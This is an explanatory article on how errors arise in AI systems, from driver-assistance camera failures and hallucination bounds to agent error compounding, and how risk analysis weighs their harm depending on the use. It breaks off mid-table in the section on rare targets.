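# Errors in AI systems: where they come from, how much harm they do, and how they are managed

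## What is an error in an AI system, and how does it lead to harm?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer systems that perform tasks such as recognising objects in pictures, answering questions or steering a car, mostly by applying patterns extracted from large collections of examples. Like people doing the same tasks, they make mistakes. A photo app that labels a dog as a wolf may do no harm, but a car that fails to detect a stop sign can kill someone. There are usually several steps between something going wrong and someone getting hurt, and safety engineers have names for them.

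A *fault* is a defect or disturbance in a system's hardware, software, data or surroundings that can cause an error, such as mud on a camera lens, a mislabelled photograph or a failing memory chip. An *error* is a wrong output or action, such as reporting a clear road when a pedestrian is standing on it. *Harm* is the damage an error does to people, property or rights. Faults don't always lead to errors, or errors to harm. A fault can remain for years in code that never runs without causing an error, and most drivers have made errors that hurt nobody.

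The words come from dependability engineering, the study of computers that people have to be able to rely on, where "error" has a narrower meaning. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as the part of a system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a failure as the moment when the system's service departs from correct service. Under this definition, a wrong number in memory is already an error, even if the program overwrites it before anything depends on it. In what follows, "error" means a wrong output or action, as in everyday speech, which is close to what the paper calls a failure. In the paper's scheme, the chain also repeats inside a system. When one component fails, its wrong output becomes a fault for the next component, which may pass on a wrong output of its own.

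### How a model produces an output

Most present-day AI systems are built around a *model*, a very long formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. To build a model that finds traffic signs, developers collect photographs in which people have marked the signs. A training program runs a photograph through the formula, compares the result with the marking, and shifts each adjustable number slightly in the direction that would have brought the result closer to the marking. After a great many corrections, the developers usually freeze the numbers and install the model in the car. The formula then takes each camera image as a grid of brightness values, multiplies and adds these values through many layers, and produces a set of scores, such as 0.93 for "stop sign" and 0.04 for "advertisement". Ordinary software applies a rule to the scores, for instance that any score above 0.5 counts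 as a sign. A chatbot's model works in much the same way, except that its scores rank possible next fragments of text. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the formula again.

A model that recognizes stop signs contains no written definition of one. In conventional programming, a team interprets a written specification and codes it. In machine learning, as Steimers and Schneider (2022) point out in *Sources of Risk of AI Systems*, the training data have to convey the specification implicitly. The model therefore reproduces gaps and coincidences in the data. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook, gives the example of models that label dogs in snow as wolves and fail to find cows on a beach, because the training photographs mostly showed each animal against its usual background. Such a model does every multiplication correctly, so a programmer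 searching for a bug would find none, but the answer is still wrong. The car industry has a separate standard for hazards of this type, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), which covers "functional insufficiencies", where the specification was inadequate or the performance fell short of it.

Errors from this source are systematic rather than random. In another example from *Planning for Mistakes*, a train's obstacle detector might be right 99.99 percent of the time and still consistently miss wheelchair users.

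### False positives and false negatives

A system that looks for something can report it when it is absent, which is a *false positive*, or miss it when it is present, which is a *false negative*. Suppose a car passes 1,000 junctions, of which 100 have a stop sign. The software finds 95 of the signs and also reports a sign at 9 junctions that have none. It is right at 986 junctions, an accuracy of 98.6 percent, but it misses 5 of the 100 signs, a false-negative rate of 5 percent. That rate matters most to crossing traffic. The false-positive rate is 9 out of 900, or 1 percent. Developers can reduce one kind of error, while increasing the other, by moving the threshold, which is the score at which the software reports a sign. With a low threshold, such as 0.3, the car misses fewer signs but stops more often for nothing. The threshold that does the least expected harm (harm weighted by its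 probability) depends on the use.

Some false positives are easy to correct. *Omission and commission errors underlying AI failures* (Chanda and Banerjee, 2022) describes a driver in eastern China whom an AI traffic camera reported for holding a phone. The picture showed him scratching his face, and the traffic authority cancelled the ticket after he complained.

Other errors could have done lasting damage but did not. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than four years investigating Tesla cars that braked without apparent reason. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) lists about 25,900 incidents among 695,000 cars, with no crashes or injuries. The brakes themselves were sound. According to The Brake Report's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Phantom Braking Probe*, the complaints centred on software that misread the road ahead and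 braked unnecessarily. A sudden stop on a motorway can easily cause a rear-end collision, so presumably distance or an attentive driver behind prevented one each time.

### Where errors enter

An error can start in any part of the system, or outside it:

- in the surroundings and the sensors, when low sun, fog or dirt spoils what a camera records;
- in the data, when a map is out of date or a hospital system attaches the wrong patient's record;
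- in the model, when the training examples taught it a misleading pattern;
- in the software around the model, when a program crops an image wrongly or delivers a correct result too late;
- in the chips, where radiation, for instance, can flip a stored digit from 0 to 1;
- in the person using the result, who may misunderstand it, ignore it or trust it too much.

Hardware is easy to overlook as a source of risk in AI systems. Steimers and Schneider, who work at the occupational safety institute of the German statutory accident insurance, used the research literature to list the sources of risk specific to AI. They compared the list with work on quality assurance, requirements from the European Union's draft AI law and the current work of an international standards committee, and found its technical part complete. They then checked whether a risk assessment based on the list would have covered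 the technical defects that investigators found after fatal accidents in recent years. The list did well, except that it left out hardware, and some of the accidents were traced to hardware weaknesses. Steimers and Schneider then added hardware to the list.

Their final taxonomy has eight sources of risk in two blocks. The ethical block consists of fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The reliability block consists of the complexity of the task and its environment, transparency and explainability, security, system hardware, and technological maturity. Some of these sources do not introduce errors themselves. A model that nobody understands, for example, is not wrong more often for that reason, but its errors are harder to find and correct. The two researchers put the degree of automation in the ethical block but acknowledge that it also affects safety, because it determines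 how much chance a person has to step in.

The international standard on AI risk management has a similar list. According to *ISO/IEC 23894:2023*, a summary by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the standard names complexity of environment, lack of transparency, level of automation, machine learning, hardware, the system's life cycle and technology readiness. Steimers and Schneider consulted the standards committee's work while compiling their own list, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. The check against real accidents is better evidence, but they do not claim that their list is complete, and a new accident could expose another gap.

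A system can act wrongly even when no component gives a wrong answer. Chanda and Banerjee identify 28 factors in failures, sorted by stage (input, processing, output) and by whether somebody did the wrong thing or left out something necessary. One of their examples of omission is a driverless shuttle bus in Las Vegas. The bus detected a delivery truck reversing into its path and correctly stopped, but it stopped too close and did not sound its horn. The operator on board could not sound it either, because company policy required the manual controller to be locked in a storage compartment. The truck driver had seen the bus and assumed that it would keep a reasonable distance. He turned to watch a pedestrian, and his truck scraped the bus.

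### Accidents, attacks and misuse

People can also introduce faults on purpose. Steimers and Schneider cite experiments in which stickers on traffic signs caused models to misclassify the signs with a high success rate. A sticker and a splash of mud both reach the model as changes in brightness values. Avižienis and colleagues accordingly distinguish attacks from other faults by the objective of the person responsible: "a malicious external fault is an attack". An attack then leads to harm through the same chain as an accidental fault.

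However, the difference between dirt and an attacker matters a great deal when predicting how often a model will fail. Tests on ordinary images give some idea of how often dirt will cause an error. But *Planning for Mistakes* warns that a model with 99.99 percent accuracy in testing can be wrong most of the time under attack, because the attacker searches for inputs that make it fail.

Deliberate misuse need not involve any error. If a swindler asks a chatbot for a convincing letter and gets one, the output is what the user wanted. Carelessness and bad judgement count as accidental, so an operator who skips a procedure without realising the possible consequences has introduced a non-malicious fault.

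### From a dirty lens to a crash

Suppose a lorry on a wet country road throws up mud, which dries on the forward camera lens of a car with driver-assistance software. The mud on the lens is a fault, but for several kilometres it has no effect because it blocks only a piece of sky. Then the road climbs towards a junction, and the mud covers half of a stop sign in the camera's image. The model gives "stop sign" a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, so the software reports no sign. This false negative is an error, and it causes a second error when the planning software, which sets the car's speed, processes the report correctly and does not order the car to brake.

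The car enters the junction at 60 kilometres an hour. If the crossing road is empty, nothing happens, and nobody may ever learn of the error. If a van has just cleared the junction, there is a near miss, and if the van is a second later, there is a crash. The mud, the score and the decision are the same in all three cases, which is why safety investigators study near misses. The same patch of mud could also cause the opposite error if the model took it for an obstacle. The car would then brake hard on an open road, and the outcome would depend on whoever was driving behind.

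The earliest way to interrupt this chain of events is to clean the lens with a washer jet, which requires software that detects the dirt. In *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) compared methods that mark the soiled regions of an image in detail with methods that judge it tile by tile, and found that detailed marking performed better. They also found imprecise markings in Woodscape, the dataset they used, and "data leakage", an overlap between training and test material that tends to inflate results. Reported scores for dirt detectors therefore deserve some caution. A dirt detector can also make both types of error, raising a false alarm over a clean lens or failing to detect a dirty one.

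The software can check image quality and treat the model's output as unreliable when the image is too dark or blurred. Developers can also test beforehand how much dirt a model tolerates. For this purpose, *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) adds artificial dirt to a public collection of driving images. It divides each image into a ten-by-ten grid and places patches at random within the cells, at light, moderate and heavy settings.

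The planning software could also prevent a collision. A map might show the junction, an earlier image might show the sign before the mud covered it, and a radar could detect the van. Even without these, the software can slow the car down if it detects that the view is degraded, which gives everyone more time. Finally, the driver can brake if a warning arrives early enough, and so can the driver of the van.

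NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes real crashes of this type, in which glare or airborne matter such as dust, rather than mud, impaired the cameras' view. FSD (Full Self-Driving) is a Tesla driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone and needs a supervising driver. When Tesla began to abandon radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, that software did not detect the problem or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. In some, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it. The agency counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the detection software might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars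 had had it.

NHTSA was looking for crashes when it found these nine, so its count leaves out the times when glare washed out the image but the road happened to be clear. Comparing the nine crashes with the 25,900 harmless braking incidents therefore doesn't show how much deadlier missed hazards are than false alarms.

The investigation was still going on in July 2026, when the agency sent Tesla more questions. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) adds that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what the system could handle, or that it was up to them to intervene. The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, and how much longer it takes to alert the driver.

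## Why is no person or AI system free of error?

Cleaning a dirty lens or fixing a bug can prevent some errors, but others would remain even if every component worked perfectly. Several separate arguments support this. Some apply to any decision-maker, human or machine, while others apply only to language models at a certain stage of training or to tasks with many steps.

### Different causes, identical evidence

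Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic with a fever and a cough, and each has one of two diseases, A or B. Six hundred have no other symptom, and of these, 420 have A and 180 have B. The other 400 also have a rash, and of these, 20 have A and 380 have B. If the doctor must diagnose from the symptoms alone, the best rule is to diagnose B when there is a rash and A when there is none. This rule is wrong for 180 + 20 = 200 patients, or 20 percent.

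No other rule does better, because the doctor cannot tell patients with the same symptoms apart. Varying the diagnosis at random causes more errors. Suppose the doctor diagnosed A in a random 70 percent of the patients without a rash, to match the proportion who have it. The doctor would then be wrong about 42 percent of all patients without a rash, instead of 30 percent.

Statisticians call this minimum the *Bayes error*. If *x* is the evidence and *y* the true answer, then

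Bayes error = average over all cases of [1 − max *P*(*y* | *x*)],

where max *P*(*y* | *x*) is the probability of the most likely answer given the evidence. More training cannot lower the Bayes error, since the rule above already uses the exact proportions. More evidence can. A blood test that separated the two diseases perfectly would reduce it to zero. The argument therefore proves that errors are unavoidable for a given task with given evidence. It has no force for multiplication, where the question fully determines the answer.

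### Rare cases and limited data

In practice nobody knows the exact proportions, so people and machines have to estimate them from a limited number of cases. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, there is a 37 percent chance that 10,000 randomly chosen records contain no cases of it.

The mathematician Alan Turing found a way to estimate how much a set of records is missing, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI. The chance that the next case is of a new kind is roughly the share of past cases whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 150 of 10,000 patient records each show a diagnosis that appears in no other record, about 1.5 percent of future patients will have a disease that the records lack.

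People and AI systems can get an unfamiliar case right when it follows a pattern they have learned from other cases. Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. By contrast, OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a model that has to work out pets' birthdays from their photographs. Birthdays are essentially random, so a million photographs of other pets don't help with the next one.

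Sometimes the pattern exists but the model is the wrong kind to use it. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Such models process text in fragments of several letters, which makes letters hard to count. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, first spelled the word letter by letter and got the right answer, 1. Better design can remove errors like this one, so they shouldn't count as evidence that errors are inevitable.

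### A lower bound for language models

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement generated by a language model. Kalai and colleagues prove that some models will hallucinate even if their training text contains no falsehoods. The proof concerns *base models*, which have been through only the first stage of training, in which they learn to imitate a large body of text.

The proof links generating statements to judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid, drawn from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if its probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The result is

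err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of test statements it misjudges, |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures poor *calibration*, or how far the model's confidence differs from how often it is right. In words, the model's error rate is at least twice the rate at which it misjudges statements, minus two corrections that are often small.

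Each of the two ways to misjudge a statement produces the factor of 2. When the model accepts an error, its probability of generating that error is above 1/|E|, while the error's probability in the test is 1/(2|E|). When the model rejects valid statements, their share of the training text is twice their share of the test, because only half of the test is valid. A well-calibrated model gives low-probability statements about the same total probability as the training text does. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must go to errors.

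For birthdays, the first correction is small because each person has 364 wrong dates. The second, δ, tends to be small after the first stage of training. If δ were large, simply scaling some probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, and training searches for such improvements.

Kalai and colleagues then apply the result to facts that follow no pattern. With a probability of at least 99 percent,

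err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *N* is the number of training examples, |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, and sr, the *singleton rate*, is the share of examples whose fact appears exactly once in training. It may seem odd that these facts matter, since the model has at least seen them. They matter because of Turing's estimate: many facts seen once are a sign of many more never seen at all. If 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthday facts. The full formula gives slightly less, about 18 percent minus δ for 100 million examples. For 10,000 examples the correction is so large that the bound is useless.

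The published version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), cites follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between singletons and hallucinations. It also notes that books and articles tend to appear many times in training text, yet models have often invented references to them. This is consistent with a lower bound, but it means that singletons are only part of the explanation.

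The theorem does not cover every system. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system that combines a database of questions and answers with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. The bound does not apply to such a system because it is not built to imitate the training text.

### Tests that reward guessing

Developers train base models further, partly to reduce false statements, and this helps. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this training by rewarding guesses. On most of them, a correct answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. Even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Of ten influential tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

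The 2026 paper compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| No answer | 2.6% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks first by accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the deduction in the question. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 50 percent for a one-point penalty and 75 percent for a three-point penalty.

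They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, which withheld an answer when two attempts disagreed. It reduced errors in all four, but it also reduced accuracy, which fell from 71 to 61 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. With one point deducted for each error, the same model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the safeguard, which is good evidence that common scoring can hide an improvement. To find out how many of today's hallucinations come from such scoring, someone would have to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules.

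### Errors over many steps

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps, using tools and taking actions. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what happened before, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *pⁿ*. At 99 percent per step, it completes 100 steps without an error in about 37 percent of runs. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so in about 90 percent of runs.

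If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it can complete ln *s* / ln *p* steps with a success rate of *s*. For a success rate of one half, that is about 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9 percent. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) therefore argues that gains in accuracy that look tiny on short tests can be valuable in long tasks. The formula assumes that steps are independent, accuracy stays constant and a single error ruins the task. But the paper's own experiments show that real models' accuracy changes over a long task and that they sometimes correct their mistakes.

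Dependence between steps can raise or lower the success rate. If one run in 100 goes wrong at every step and the other 99 are perfect, accuracy per step is still 99 percent, but 99 percent of runs succeed, compared with 37 percent for 100 independent steps. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found a case where dependence may have lowered the rate. The model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8 percent of short tasks. With independent errors, it would have succeeded on 0.758⁴, or 33 percent, of tasks about four times as long, but it succeeded on 22.2 percent. The paper attributes the gap to agents sticking to a wrong hypothesis once they have formed it. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, which would have the same effect.

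Researchers disagree about whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that results on a set of research-engineering tasks fit a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks would then succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks. A constant risk also implies that the tasks an agent completes 80 percent of the time are about 3.1 times shorter than those it completes half the time, but *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which supplied Ord's data, found them 4 to 6 times shorter. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found the opposite in long runs, where accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

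*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains why comparing tasks of different lengths cannot settle the question. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent risk of failing in each minute of a hard task and a 1 percent risk in each minute of an easy one. After half an hour, nearly all the runs still going are on easy tasks, so the average risk has fallen even though the risk within each task never changed. To measure how risk changes within a task, researchers have to run the same task many times.

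An agent that notices and repairs its errors can do far better than *pⁿ*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a model in which a run is sound, contaminated by an error, or failed. If, at each step, a sound run has a 3 percent chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5 percent chance of failing, about 11 percent of runs survive 100 steps. Adding a 50 percent chance at each step that a contaminated run recovers raises this to about 77 percent.

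In 2,518 agent runs that the paper cites from earlier work, the agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports that asking a model to correct its reasoning without an outside check doesn't reliably help and can make its answers worse. In one comparison, a model that was right 66 percent of the time corrected 26.8 percent of its errors, while a model that was right 94 percent of the time corrected only 16.7 percent, perhaps because its remaining errors were harder. An outside check, such as running a program, gives the agent information it didn't have when it made the error.

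### Human error

The limits on evidence and experience apply to people too, and people also fail at things they know how to do. The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), distinguished slips, lapses and mistakes. A *slip* is a failure of attention, as when a doctor means to write 10 milligrams and writes 100. A *lapse* is a failure of memory, as when she forgets to order a test. A *mistake* is a wrong plan carried out as intended, as when she treats a heart attack as indigestion. More knowledge can prevent some mistakes, but it does little to prevent slips and lapses, which are common among experts doing routine work.

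Medicine has some of the most detailed estimates of how often people err. In *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (2023), Newman-Toker and colleagues estimated that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 Americans a year, with a plausible range from 598,000 to just over a million. They multiplied the number of new cases of dangerous vascular diseases, infections and cancers by rates of error and serious harm from earlier studies. On average, doctors missed or delayed the diagnosis in 11.1 percent of these cases, and in 4.4 percent the error caused serious harm. The researchers then extrapolated to all other diseases. Under more conservative assumptions, the total was 549,000.

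Any bias in the underlying studies carries through such a multiplication. Newman-Toker also led a 2022 review for a US government agency, which estimated that 5.7 percent of emergency department visits involve a misdiagnosis. The American College of Emergency Physicians objected that this figure relied on a handful of studies from other countries. Hayward and Hofer had already questioned death counts based on medical records in *Estimating Hospital Deaths Due to Medical Errors* (2001). They had doctors review the records of patients who had died in hospital. The reviewers rated 22.7 percent of the deaths as at least possibly preventable, but estimated that only 0.5 percent of the patients would have lived another three months in good cognitive health with the best care. Many of the patients were dying anyway. The number of deaths that errors cause is therefore much less certain than the fact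 that doctors misdiagnose a substantial share of serious illness.

### Declining to answer

OpenAI argues that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can *abstain*, or decline to answer, when it is uncertain. In the clinic example, a doctor who diagnosed only the patients with a rash and referred the others to a specialist would make 20 errors instead of 200. But she would leave 600 of the 1,000 patients undiagnosed and still misdiagnose 5 percent of the rest. She would have to refer every patient to avoid all errors.

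By abstaining, a model can avoid many wrong answers while losing few correct ones. When Kalai and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to answer every SimpleQA question, its accuracy rose by 5.8 percentage points, but its error rate rose by 55.9 points, to 76.7 percent. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, two small models were each right 38.8 percent of the time, but Llama-3.1-8B, which abstained more, hallucinated in 30 percent of cases and Gemma-2-9B in 58.7 percent. Three other models declined roughly half of the questions, which makes a system much less useful.

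The person who takes over declined cases can also make errors, and some tasks can't be declined. A self-driving car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour has to brake, steer or continue within the next second, and even braking can be the wrong choice.

In some areas of mathematics, also, no program can correctly answer every yes-or-no question, so a program that must always answer yes or no will sometimes be wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) considers programs that always respond but may abstain instead of saying yes or no. In a formal theory of arithmetic, no such program can say yes to every provable statement and no to every refutable one, so one that never errs must abstain on some statements that the theory can prove or refute. This holds for any kind of AI, but it is a worst-case result and doesn't estimate how often a system will fail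 in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) proves that, in the worst case, every language model errs on infinitely many inputs, but argues that this is not a practical problem. Infinitely many inputs can still be so rare in use that hardly anyone meets one.

### How far current methods reduce failures

The most comprehensive review of the practical evidence is the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It covers general-purpose AI, such as chatbots and the agents built on them. The February 2026 edition found that these systems had generally become more reliable since January 2025 and that many kinds of failure, including hallucinations, had become less likely. Developers achieved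 this partly by training models on difficult inputs and by giving them tools, such as database lookup. These methods usually do not eliminate failures, but only reduce them, and the report concludes that no combination of them ensures the high reliability that critical domains require.

In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 percent of medical questions. Models have improved quickly, so this figure may already be out of date. The conclusion about critical domains depends less on any single failure rate than on what developers can guarantee, and even they often cannot predict how a model will fail or show that it won't. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that human professionals make mistakes too, but consider AI failures a distinct concern because they are new in kind, hard to predict and potentially very numerous, and because users tend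 to trust answers that sound confident. They also found few systematic studies of how reliable AI agents are. Some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only once people are using a system.

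## How does the harm from an error depend on what the system is used for?

Since no known method removes every error, developers and users need to know how much harm the remaining ones will do. That depends on what the system is used for as well as its error rate. A film recommendation service and a cancer clinic could use equally accurate models, but the service's errors might lead customers to watch films they don't enjoy, while the clinic's errors might kill patients.

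### Three questions about risk

According to Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answer is a list with one line for each scenario:

*R* = {(*sᵢ*, *pᵢ*, *xᵢ*)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*,

where *sᵢ* describes a scenario, *pᵢ* is its probability and *xᵢ* is the damage it would do. In this definition the risk *R* is the whole list.

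A *hazard* is a source of danger, and the risk it poses depends on the circumstances. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, the ocean is the same hazard for everyone, but crossing it in a rowing boat is much riskier than crossing it in a liner. Similarly, a model that misses 5 percent of tumours poses a small risk if two radiologists also read every scan, and a large one if nobody does.

The probabilities depend on what the analyst knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said it was safe to reach in, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. A hospital that buys a model without seeing the developer's test results may be in a similar position.

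Critics of an early study of nuclear reactor safety pointed out that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick suggest adding a category for all the scenarios nobody has thought of and estimating its probability like any other. The estimate can always use at least one piece of evidence, which is that no such scenario has happened yet. This evidence is stronger for a system with a long history of use than for one that went on sale last month.

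### Expected harm

When a system makes many similar decisions, analysts often condense the list into one number. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, part of an online engineering textbook, gives the usual formula for a single scenario, the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences. For a whole series of decisions this becomes

expected harm = number of decisions × error rate × average harm per error.

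The table compares a shop's recommender, which suggests products to customers, with a tool that looks for cancer in scans. All the figures are assumed.

| | Recommender | Screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 suggestions | 1,000 scans |
| Error rate | 90% | 0.1% |
| Errors | 900,000 unwanted suggestions | 1 missed cancer |
| Harm per error | $0.001 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | $900 | $1,000,000 |

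The screening tool does about 1,100 times as much harm as the recommender, even though it is wrong only once in a thousand times and the recommender is wrong nine times out of ten. The recommender would have to make 1.1 billion suggestions to do as much harm.

Both dollar values are guesses. The tenth of a cent is for the moment a customer spends looking at an unwanted product, and the million dollars is for the damage from a missed cancer. Some cancers grow so slowly that the next scan finds them in time, so the average harm from a miss is smaller than the worst case. But even at $10,000 per miss, the screening tool would still do more harm than the recommender. The table also leaves out false alarms. If the tool sent 50 healthy people for further tests, at $500 each in money and worry, that would add $25,000, which alone is far more than the recommender's total.

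An unwanted suggestion may not be an error. *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a chapter of a design guide from PAIR, Google's research group on people and AI, points out that users may regard a recommender that is useful 60 percent of the time as a success or a failure, depending on what they want from it. A customer who buys one of ten recommended products has probably been well served, since ignoring the other nine took a few seconds.

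The expected harm doesn't settle whether the clinic should use the tool, because doctors working without it would also miss cancers.

### What an average can hide

Suppose system A makes 1,000 small errors a year, each costing $1,000. System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an accident that costs $1 billion, and otherwise does no harm. The expected harm is $1 million a year for both. System A's owner can budget for the loss each year. System B's owner has a 99 percent chance of going ten years without a loss, and may conclude that the system is safe.

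For this reason Kaplan and Garrick reject the common phrase "risk is probability times consequence" and prefer "probability *and* consequence". They draw the risk as a curve, which gives the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Two points on it are enough to tell A from B:

| Chance, in one year, of harm above | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% |
| $10 million | almost 0% | 0.1% |

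Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes. Kaplan and Garrick recommend a family of curves instead of a single one, because the probabilities are themselves uncertain. For example, if System B's accident has never happened, nobody can be sure that its chance is one in 1,000 rather than one in 100. The expected harm is ten times larger if the chance is one in 100.

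The average is still a good guide when errors are small, numerous and independent, because the actual total will be close to it. It is a poor guide when a single accident could kill many people or bankrupt the company that has to pay for the damage.

### Circumstances that raise the stakes

The harm from an error depends not only on how bad it is at first but also heavily on whether anyone can correct it. If a bank's fraud detector wrongly blocks a payment, the customer might lose $500. If a phone call costs the customer $20 worth of time and gets the money back in 95 percent of cases, the average harm is 0.95 × $20 + 0.05 × $520 = $45. Without any way to appeal, it is $500. The driver in eastern China whom a traffic camera reported for scratching his face was able to appeal, and had to do little more than complain. Operators also learn from appeals about errors that would otherwise go unrecorded.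 But an appeal can't undo a death, or an operation for a disease the patient didn't have.

Errors do more damage the longer they continue. If a program underpays 1,000 benefit claimants by $50 a month, they lose $50,000 in total if someone notices after a month and $1.2 million if it takes two years. A shopper can see at once that a suggestion is useless, but a patient whose cancer is missed gets a reassuring letter and has no reason to come back until symptoms appear. *Errors + Graceful Failure* uses the term "background errors" for errors that neither the user nor the system notices, and warns that they may have significant consequences if they go undetected for long. User complaints are unlikely to reveal them, so the guide recommends a separate programme of testing.

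The harm from an error also depends on how many people it affects and on their situation. In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) borrow a scheme from research on natural disasters that divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the number of people and buildings within its reach, and the vulnerability is how badly the eruption would affect them, which depends, for example, on shelters and evacuation plans. They point out that even a minimal hazard can be a large risk when enough people are exposed to it. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice in one conversation in a million does so 100 times a day if it has 100 million conversations a day. If a chatbot suggests a dose that is ten times too high, an exhausted parent is more vulnerable than a pharmacist, who would probably notice the error.

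The scheme also distinguishes three ways to reduce a risk. A company can improve its chatbot (hazard), restrict who may use it (exposure) or give users a way to check the answers (vulnerability). The risk is zero if the hazard, exposure or vulnerability is zero.

When many people depend on one model, they can all suffer from the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have one patient with an unusual type of tumour. If a different radiologist at each hospital has an independent 5 percent chance of missing it, about 50 tumours will be missed, and almost certainly between 25 and 75. If all the hospitals instead rely on one model, and there is a 5 percent chance that its training left it unable to detect this type of tumour, the expected number of misses is still 50, but the actual number will be either zero or 1,000.

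A shared model also makes second opinions less useful. If five employers judge applications independently and each wrongly rejects a good candidate 10 percent of the time, all five will reject her in one case in 100,000. If all five use the same model, with the same error rate, and it always gives the same application the same result, all five will reject her in one case in ten. But a developer who finds the mistake can correct it everywhere with one update, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 radiologists.

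### Looking for something rare

The use also determines how common the system's target is, and when the target is rare, a seemingly accurate system can be almost useless. Semiconductor Engineering, a trade publication, gives the example of Atlanta's airport, which more than two million people pass through every week. If a face-recognition system with 95 percent accuracy compared them with pictures of suspected terrorists, it would make over 100,000 mistakes a week, nearly all of them false positives. The 95 percent figure is an illustration, not a measure of current systems' accuracy.

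To work this out in full, suppose that 10 of 2,000,000 passengers are on the list, that the system misses 5 percent of those 10, and that it wrongly matches 5 percent of everyone else. On average it finds 9.5 suspects and flags about 100,000 innocent people. Only one match in about 10,500 is correct. In general, the proportion of matches that are correct is

*πt* / (*πt* + (1 − *π*)*f*),

where *π* is the proportion of people who are targets, *t* is the proportion of targets the system finds, and *f* is the false-positive rate. When targets are rare, false matches outnumber true ones unless *f* is smaller than about *πt*, which in this example is a little under five in a million. The table shows what happens as the false-positive rate falls and everything else stays the same.

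| False-positive rate | False matches a week | Matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
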